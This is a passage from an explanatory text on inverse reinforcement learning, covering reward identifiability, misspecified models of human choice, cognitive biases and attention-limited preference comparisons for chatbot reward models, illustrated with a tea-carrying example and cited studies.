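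The proof adds up the potentials along a trajectory. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all cancel except the one at the start, and the return becomes G − Φ(s₀). The same amount is therefore subtracted from the return of every trajectory that begins in the same state. Likewise, Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

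Ng and colleagues were looking for safe ways to give learning programs hints. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. If the rewards had been based on potentials, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away as it gained by riding towards the goal. In IRL the same theorem is a problem, because someone with rewards of 5 and −4 behaves exactly like someone with rewards of 0 and 1, although the first person seems to love reaching B and the second is indifferent to it.

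In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward is a case of potential shaping. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that this is harmless only when the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. Going round the rug takes one step more than crossing it, so adding 2 to the reward of every state raises the value of going round by 0.512 × 2, or about 1.02, more than it raises the value of crossing. The careless tea carrier preferred crossing by only 0.64, so she would now go round.

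### What behaviour determines

A person who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best in the states she visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, provided that she sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. It isn't enough to rank the other policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that some reward functions have the same optimal policies but give different rankings of the rest, except in an environment with one state and two actions. The ranking matters because training often produces a suboptimal policy, and a developer then has to choose between such policies.

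Boltzmann-rational behaviour is more informative because its frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another. If the careful tea carrier crosses the rug on 35 percent of her trips and β = 1, the gap between her two options must be 0.64. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such frequencies leave open for the maximum-causal-entropy model. With n states and k actions, and a reward for each pair, there are n × k unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. With β = 1, the reward functions that fit are

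R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. Whatever v the analyst picks turns out to be the value function for the resulting reward, so a policy gives no direct information about how good it is to be in a state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

Setting v to zero gives an odd but valid solution in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. The careful tea carrier would get −1.06 for stepping onto the rug, −0.42 for going round, and nothing for the tea's arrival. The difference between the two actions is still 0.64. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in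 the same environment. An analyst can therefore calculate how much better one policy is than another without learning what the person values.

Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the outcome of each action. Behaviour then determines only the average reward of each action over its possible outcomes, because the person chooses the action but not the outcome. Rewards with the same averages rank policies the same way as long as the outcome probabilities don't change.

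### What comparisons determine

Someone who compares two full trajectories under the Boltzmann model responds to their returns and nothing else. With unlimited data, the machine knows the exact probability p that the person prefers A to B, and it can run the formula backwards:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

If the person prefers crossing the rug safely to walking around it 78 percent of the time and β = 1, the difference in return is about 1.3. Comparing every trajectory with the same reference trajectory gives all the returns up to one unknown constant. That constant shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so comparisons of full trajectories determine the ranking of all policies, including which one is optimal.

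This result assumes that the evaluator sees both trajectories in full, since hidden events create further ambiguity. It also assumes that β is known. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also unknown, but this doesn't affect the ranking either.

Chatbot developers usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant added to the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm in training, because a chatbot can't choose its prompts. But a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a tax calculation does not mean the poem is the better answer.

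Comparisons of short fragments can determine even more. In the three-state chain, an evaluator could compare the step from A to B with no step at all. If the step earns 0, she picks it half the time, and if it earns 5, over 99 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. But this assumes people judge a fragment by its rewards. If they judge it by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, the comparisons can't reveal potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change how much worse an action is than the best one.

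| Unlimited data from | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes, and it ranks all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | A constant added to every return | Yes, and it ranks all policies |
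| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions | Yes, and it ranks all policies |
| Error-free comparisons | How large the differences are | Not always |

Combining two sources of data rules out more candidate reward functions than using either alone if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. However, Skalse and colleagues note that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, so adding another kind of feedback may help less than collecting the same kind in a different environment.

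### Why mistakes can be informative

An evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does, because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one trajectory is than another, while perfect answers show only which one is better.

Crossing the rug is a gamble between the best outcome, a safe crossing, and the worst, a spill. Going round is a certain outcome in between. These are the returns for the two kinds of tea carrier:

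| | Safe crossing | Going round | Crossing with a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6.4 | 5.12 | −12.8 |
| Careless | 6.4 | 5.12 | 0 |

The careful person and the careless person rank the three outcomes in the same order. If neither ever makes a mistake, they give identical answers to every comparison, so the machine cannot learn which of them it is serving from any number of answers. But the careful person should go round, while the careless one should take the gamble.

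With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the careless person would mistakenly prefer the spill to going round about once in 170 comparisons, and the careful person about once in 60 million. With unlimited data, the machine could tell them apart by these error rates, but nobody can measure an error rate of one in 60 million in practice. The machine would instead need trajectories of intermediate quality, so that it could measure several small gaps in reward and add them up.

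Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage depends on the form of the noise. If people clicked the wrong button in 5 percent of comparisons regardless of what was on the screen, their mistakes would reveal nothing about the size of the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues assume an intermediate case, in which people answer at random a tenth of the time and follow the Boltzmann formula otherwise. The careless person would then choose the spill 5.5 percent of the time and the careful person 5.0 percent, a much smaller contrast than before.

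A machine can also learn the relative sizes of rewards by asking about gambles directly. Suppose it asks a person how likely a spill would have to be before going round was better. If she answers without error, she will say 6.7 percent if she is careful and 20 percent if she is careless. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between all such gambles determine the returns up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor, which is enough to rank every policy.

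### Using the reward somewhere else

All these results concern the environment the data came from. If the machine uses the reward in a different environment, the remaining ambiguity can cause harm.

Let T be the reward of the table and S the reward of a spill, and suppose the other states are known to have zero reward. On the original rug, where one crossing in ten ends in a spill, going round is better by −0.064 × (T + S). The machine can infer that T + S = −10 from the fact that the careful person crosses 35 percent of the time, but a million more trips would give it only the same sum. Now suppose someone improves the rug so that only one crossing in twenty-five ends in a spill.

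| Table, spill | Advantage of going round, original rug | Advantage of going round, improved rug |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −20 (true) | 0.64 | −0.51 |
| 40, −50 | 0.64 | −2.82 |
| 0, −10 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| −5, −5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A negative number means crossing is better. The four candidates fit the old behaviour equally well, but two of them lead to the wrong choice about the improved rug.

This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' theorem, which holds for all transition probabilities because its shaping rule depends on the state the person actually reaches. The listed candidates also move reward between the table (T) and the spill (S), which changes the value of both routes equally only at the original rug's odds. Raising T by 1 and lowering S by 1 adds 0.512 to the value of either route on the original rug. On the improved rug, it adds 0.589 to crossing and 0.512 to going round.

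Economists often get a unique answer by *normalising*, for instance by setting the reward of a reference option to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues note that knowledge of the subject may justify this, as when an outside option plausibly yields nothing. Otherwise the normalisation is only a convention. An analyst who set the table's reward to zero would get −10 for a spill and wrongly predict that the tea carrier will mostly keep going round the improved rug.

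Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment can, in the worst case, make a learned reward badly wrong. Suppose the reward for stepping off the rug can depend on whether the tea spills, which happens 10 percent of the time. The true rewards, 10 without a spill and −20 with one, average 7. Rewards of 1,010 and −9,020 also average 7, as do −990 and 8,980. If the chance of a spill falls to 9 percent, the true average rises to 7.3, while the other two become 107.3 and −92.7. Larger numbers can make the step look arbitrarily good or bad. On Skalse and Abate's scale of distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, the worst-case distance is always 1. The same is true in almost any environment when the discount factor changes.

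These are worst cases over every conceivable reward function. A sensible prior rules out implausible candidates, such as one that assigns −9,020 to a spilled cup. But it cannot rule out all four rows of the table, and the data from the original rug don't distinguish among them.

### Data from several environments

Watching the same person with the improved rug does help. She should now cross about 63 percent of the time, which corresponds to 4T + S = 20. Together with T + S = −10, this gives T = 10 and S = −20.

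Cao and colleagues prove the general version for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If the machine sees behaviour under the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. Behaviour under two discount factors can also be enough. Someone with the careful person's rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 would go round 83 percent of the time, and for her the gap between the routes depends only on S, so it reveals the −20 immediately. But it would be difficult to find two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience.

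Whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward depends on their transition probabilities and discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states, in effect, that identification fails if shaping the reward in one environment has the same result as some other shaping in the second. The differences also have to be large enough to measure. Suppose the machine's estimate of how often she crosses the second rug is off by one percentage point. If that rug causes a spill on 4% of crossings, the estimate of T is off by about 0.6. If it causes a spill on 9%, barely better than the original rug, the error is about 3.3.

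Rawat and Rust report a proof that a reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified. The proof applies when the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent, which means roughly that none of them is a blend of the others.

### People who do not discount exponentially

Nearly all of this theory assumes a constant discount factor, known as *exponential discounting*. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what such people's behaviour can reveal about their rewards.

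In their example, with k = 1, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home, although nothing about the gym has changed. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals of preference.

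"Optimal" now has several meanings. A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each. They prove that the behaviour of any of the three can leave the reward too ambiguous to find the optimal policy for an exponential discounter, even if the machine knows the person's discounting perfectly. This holds in almost any environment where every run ends, unless the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

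The gym example shows how this can happen. With β = 1, a naïve person with the rewards above buys a membership 73 percent of the time and then goes home without exercising 73 percent of the time. A second naïve person, who discounts in the same way but gets 1 from buying, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits, behaves identically. But with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the first person's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, while the second's is to buy it and go home. From this behaviour alone, a machine meant to help people act on their long-term interests could not tell whether someone procrastinates or just likes buying memberships.

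Skalse and Abate do not test which of the three models fits people best. Their result also does not rule out learning from hyperbolic discounters, since other environments or direct questions could tell the two gym-goers apart.

### What the prior decides

For a Bayesian, indistinguishable reward functions have equal likelihoods, which cancel:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

If the machine starts out thinking one candidate four times as probable as the other, it will still think so after a million observations.

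In the tea example, suppose that T and S are independent in the machine's prior, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Unlimited trips past the original rug determine the sum, −10, but leave the distribution of the difference, T − S, unchanged from the prior, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 14. The posterior average is therefore −5 for the table and −5 for a spill. A robot that planned for this average would treat arriving with the tea as no better than dropping it, and would keep avoiding the rug after somebody improved it. It would assign a probability of only 12 percent to crossing the improved rug being the better choice.

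If the prior had instead been centred on 10 for the table and −10 for a spill, the same trips would have led to averages of 5 and −15. The robot would then cross the improved rug and be 59 percent sure this was right. The two robots have seen the same unlimited data and disagree only because their priors differ.

The lava in inverse reward design was an extreme case, in which the data had no bearing on its weight. In the tea example, the data determine only the sum of the two rewards, T + S, so a very precise estimate of that sum can give the impression that the machine has learned both. A single best estimate hides the difference, because in the first robot's case it would also be −5 and −5, with no sign that these numbers came partly from the prior.

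A full posterior at least shows which combinations are still uncertain, which can help in choosing what to observe next. Once T + S is known, another trip past the original rug has zero expected information gain, but a single trip past the improved rug would begin to separate the candidates.

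## When the model of the person is wrong

Watching the tea carrier walk past a second rug helps only if the machine's model of how her wants lead to her choices is correct, and real people have systematic biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine that attributes the missed deadline to a taste for short-term pleasures might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

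### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the machine cannot fix this by learning the student's biases along with the rewards, however much behaviour it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that behaviour has two hidden sources, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The machine observes only the resulting policy, p(R). To make inference as easy as possible, they assume that the machine has the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.

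Even when a person's whole policy is known, every reward function fits it if nothing is assumed about how she plans. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy. A less contrived example is a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R, who always act alike. The careful tea carrier, who values the table at 10 and a spill at −20, goes round the rug. So does someone who values the table at −10 and a spill at 20 and reliably does whatever is worst for her. Observing them with more rugs won't distinguish them, because they will make the same choice every time. Boltzmann rationality has the same symmetry. Reversing the signs of both β and the returns leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers rule out the reversed reading only by requiring β to be positive.

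When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any program for a pair that fits also yields the policy, after one extra instruction to run the planner on the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But several useless pairs are almost that simple:

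- A person who wants nothing: the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- A person who never makes a mistake: the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- A person who always fails: the same reward and planner with both signs reversed.

Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot separate those either.

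Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the useless ones. If so, a machine that preferred simplicity would reject it. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also varies between cultures, and even within one person from one conversation to the next. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be about as simple.

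The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and choosing one would amount to specifying the right pair by hand.

### Assumptions and other evidence

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour, such as what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and recommend building a few of them into machines. Requiring β to be positive is already such an assumption, and a very safe one. Less obvious assumptions are riskier, because if a machine is built on the wrong assumption that a habit is a mistake, observing the person continue the habit will not correct the error.

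Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. These exactly opposite reward functions lead to the same call through different calculations, so someone who could read Alice's "program" could tell which she wants. They would first have to know what the program's symbols mean, and nobody knows this for a human brain.

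Shah and colleagues tried another kind of evidence, behaviour in tasks where the person's goal is already known. If we know that the student wanted to finish on time, we can learn about the student's planning from a missed deadline. The method assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour from the known rewards, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce behaviour in new tasks. A second version needs no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations, in the hope that the learned planner will stay close to optimal.

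They tested both on small grid mazes with 12 simulated demonstrators. There were six types, each with and without random noise: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How the machine modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
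| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without an optimal planner as its starting point, the network could explain behaviour by any mixture of wants and biases, and the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes it predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer who judged these models by how well they predict people would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring what people want.

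Shah and colleagues were nevertheless lukewarm about learning biases, because neural networks are imperfect planners. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 percent and the learned planners about 87. But the exact algorithm averaged only 72 percent over all 12 demonstrators and scored under 10 percent on two of the noisy ones. Exact planning is better when its assumption about the person is right, but that isn't known in advance.

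### Writing the bias into the model

The alternative is to describe a bias by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, the gym-goer's problem. Its simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch. A naïve person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

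The machine takes every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise on a grid, computes the probability of the observed walks under each one, and applies Bayes' rule. In one test, the data were three lunches, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gave a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise.

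Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to compare this with, so they asked 50 people, and 54 percent also chose the café. The margin of error is seven points, so that result is consistent with an even split. The comparison also tests only whether the model shares people's normative assumptions, though in Armstrong and Mindermann's view there is nothing more basic to test against.

The same walk can have several explanations, and a hand-built model can assign probabilities only to those its designers included. When Evans and colleagues told people that a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, but not whether the walker knew, many explained the detour as a failed attempt to get noodles. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more likely than temptation, both in people's judgments and in the model's inferences.

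### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with different biases by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Lowering the discount factor, for instance, makes a person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. The machine inferred the reward from their behaviour using the correct model of the bias. In small random tasks, every bias except a form of loss aversion had some setting at which the machine learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

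A bias can help a machine infer rewards by making people with different rewards behave differently. In a simulated motorway merge, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they valued speed. Watching them removed only 0.3 percent of the machine's uncertainty about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but those who cared a lot tried to overtake by going off the road. Watching the three-step drivers removed half of the uncertainty. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator is another example, because its error rates reveal how much better one option is than another.

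The benefit disappears if the machine's model of the person is wrong. When Chan and colleagues had the machine treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the results were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never notices a large one further off. The machine assumes that she saw both, and infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. If its confidence in this wrong answer rises from 50 to 90 percent, it is further from the truth than when it started.

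It was often enough to model the right kind of bias. A machine told that a person was short-sighted, but not by how much, usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The people were all simulated with one bias each, whereas real people have many at once.

### How much does a small error matter?

Nobody will write down a perfect model of human choice. Skalse and Abate remark that doing so would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Two groups have studied this and reached conclusions that seem opposite.

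Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a bad case. They measure error in the model by the KL divergence between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of demonstrations one can construct a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's choice probabilities differ from the model's only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data. Real biases are unlikely to be concentrated around those actions.

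For better-behaved people they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so a better model guarantees a smaller bound on the error. This has two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits best, which the previous section showed is rarely true. The other is *strong log-concavity*, where the constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never make a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. That sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it fails.

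Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and the machine had to infer where the pad was. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers changed its model of the players in steps from a near-optimal pilot to a policy cloned from the real players. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and each step moved the model directly towards the players' real behaviour, a direction that someone improving a model in practice doesn't know.

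The pessimistic analysis concerns what a machine would conclude from unlimited data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) count a model as robust to an error if the inferred reward still has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
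|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is unknown even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the tea example, the careful person's γ is 0.8, and she crosses the rug on 35 percent of her trips. If the machine knows that the table is worth 10 but assumes that γ is 0.9, it infers a spill penalty of −7.9 instead of −20. If somebody later corrects γ to 0.8 but keeps the inferred reward, crossing is worth 5.25 and going round 5.12, so the machine carries her tea across the rug that she usually avoids.

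Requiring exactly the same ranking is strict, and Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct discount factors to give nearly correct rewards. A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced the yes-or-no test with their 0-to-1 distance between reward functions, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. They show that the standard noisy models keep the error below a limit ε only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

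The two groups disagree more about what counts as a large error than about people. Suppose someone's two options differ in value by only 0.02, so that with β = 1 she picks the better one 50.5 percent of the time. A slight habit of choosing whatever is on the left lowers this to 49.5 percent, and the machine infers a difference of −0.02. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error is only 0.0016. On Skalse and Abate's scale the error is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred reward ranks the two options in the wrong order. A machine that plans with this reward will choose the worse option every time. She loses only 0.02 each time, so the mistake hardly matters here. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in a reward, so they do not try to bound the loss from acting on an inferred reward.

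Together, these results support working on better models of people but give little reason to trust any particular model. Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only under conditions that a developer usually can't check. Skalse and Abate's theorems and their results on changed environments describe worst cases.

### People who are still learning

The models fail when the demonstrator is still learning the task, because her policy changes during the record. Suppose the careful tea carrier is new to the house and thinks the rug is safe. She crosses it on 78 percent of her early trips. After some spills she knows the true odds, and she crosses on 35 percent of her later trips. If a machine pools equal numbers of early and late trips, the crossing rate is 56 percent. If it also assumes she knew the odds throughout, it infers a spill penalty of about −6 instead of −20.

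Discarding the early trips would fix this, but they are useful to a machine that models the learning. A careless newcomer would also start at 78 percent, then settle at 65 percent once she knew the odds. The size of the drop therefore shows how much a person minds spills. Interpreting it requires knowing what she has experienced so far and how quickly she learns from it, because a slow learner can look like someone who doesn't mind spills.

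Hong and colleagues also simulated Lunar Lander pilots at different stages of training. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the pilots' level of training decreased. Each pilot's skill stayed fixed, so the test covers beginners but not people who improve while the machine is collecting data.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Comparisons of chatbot answers have their own version of the problem, because evaluators have limited time and attention. If people choose one answer 52 percent of the time, a reward model concludes that the two are nearly equal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates two reasons for such a result. The comparison may be *hard because close*, meaning that the answers really are about equally good. Or it may be *hard because hidden*, meaning that one is much better but the difference takes effort to see, like a false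 claim in a fluent paragraph. Xing lets β vary from one comparison to the next:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × (difference in reward)

Here β measures how much of the difference in reward the evaluator notices, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. The difference in reward is the one the evaluator would find after careful thought. With η = 0, the formula gives 52 percent both for a difference of 0.08 with β = 1 and for a difference of 4 with β = 0.02. Economists who study *rational inattention* derive a similar formula by assuming that people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more. Xing uses this theory to motivate the formula but does not derive the formula from it in general.

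Uneven attention from evaluators can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C are answers to a tax question, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so C's mistakes stand out when they are side by side. A has a different layout, so evaluators have to work to see that it is better than B or C.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Share choosing the better answer |
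|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

These numbers are an instance of Xing's example. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks highest.

This happens because maximum likelihood matches observed and expected counts, as it did in maximum-entropy IRL, and for comparisons the count is each answer's total number of wins. If every pair appears equally often, the answer with the highest overall win rate gets the highest reward. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 64 percent, because B gets so many easy wins against C. More votes in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. Collecting many more comparisons of A with B would put A first, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the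 developer chose to ask about.

Xing also gives a test for whether any reward function could produce a set of choices. The log-odds around every closed loop must add up to zero. Going from A to B to C and back to A, they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no reward function fits. But passing the test doesn't prove that the fitted reward is right. If evaluators consistently favour short answers, a reward for shortness can fit their choices perfectly. Whatever the rewards, some combination of attention and habit reproduces the data exactly, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to chatbots.

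Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1, and a developer wants to identify it with at most a 5 percent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, the developer needs at least 4 votes when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1. A developer with a fixed budget may learn more by paying fewer evaluators to read carefully.

Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops that no reward can represent accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, measured by weighted squares. In simulations where sampling noise was the only source of loops, the average was 2.5 percent, and a share as large as 4.2 percent would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The excess is real but small, and a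 single score per model describes these votes well. The excess was largest for coding questions, where checking an answer takes the most work. That fits the attention theory, but Xing cautions that combining votes from different people and prompts can also create loops.

### Pools of people with different tastes

Differing tastes can produce exactly the percentages in the tax example. Suppose all the evaluators pay full attention, but 60 percent of them think A is the best answer and 40 percent think it is the worst. In both groups, 88 percent prefer B to C. Then 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C. The reward model is the same as before and ranks B highest, but the chatbot should now give A only to the first group and usually give B to the second.

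Telling whether the cause is taste or inattention requires a record of who cast each vote, not just the votes. If tastes differ, everyone who picks A over B also picks A over C. If inattention is the cause and people's slips are independent, someone who picks A over B is no more likely than anyone else to pick A over C.

Ranking options by their overall win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. A developer who pools judgments from evaluators with different tastes and fits one reward model to them is in effect using this rule, probably without intending to. Under this rule, adding or removing an option can change the order of the others, just as removing C from the example would put A ahead of B.

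The pooled reward also gives little weight to strong preferences, because each person gets only one vote per comparison, however much is at stake for them. Suppose a chatbot suggests either a recipe with peanuts or one without. For 80 percent of people the peanut version is better by 1, and for the 20 percent who are allergic it is worse by 10. With β = 1, the first group picks the peanut version 73 percent of the time and the second almost never, so 58 percent of all votes are for peanuts. The fitted reward favours peanuts by 0.34, although people lose 1.2 from them on average. Each person in the example follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, but the pooled votes do not.

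A model that learned a distribution of rewards for each answer, instead of one number, could at least show that the peanut recipe is very bad for somebody. Finding out who is allergic would be better. Even with complete records, someone must decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

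### Adjusting β for each comparison

If uneven attention distorts the fitted reward, a developer could try to undo the distortion by giving each comparison its own β. In the tax example, the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Dividing them by β values of 0.4, 0.2 and 2 recovers the true differences of 1, 2 and 1, which put A first.

The β values have to be estimated from something other than the votes. Xing suggests measuring response times and eye movements. These need careful interpretation, since a fast answer can mean that the difference was obvious or that the evaluator didn't bother to look. Developers could also plant test questions, similar to Shah and colleagues' tasks with known rewards. If a hidden error makes an answer worse by 2 and only 60 percent of evaluators choose the correct version, then β for errors of that kind is about 0.2. This estimate assumes that the developer knows how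 bad the planted error is, and that evaluators are as attentive to real errors as to planted ones.

Dividing by a small β also magnifies errors. If the true β is 0.2 and the developer uses 0.1, the inferred reward difference is twice what it should be. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any sampling noise in the log-odds by ten.

A positive β also cannot reverse the direction of a choice. Suppose evaluators like confident answers, and only 40 percent of them choose a correct but hesitant answer over a confident wrong one. Any positive β implies that the wrong answer is better, and a smaller β implies a larger gap. The developer has to estimate the evaluators' habit of favoring confidence, which is η in Xing's formula, and subtract it before dividing by β. When evaluators never receive the information that separates two answers, β is zero and the developer cannot infer from their choices which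 answer is better.

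## What goes wrong when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

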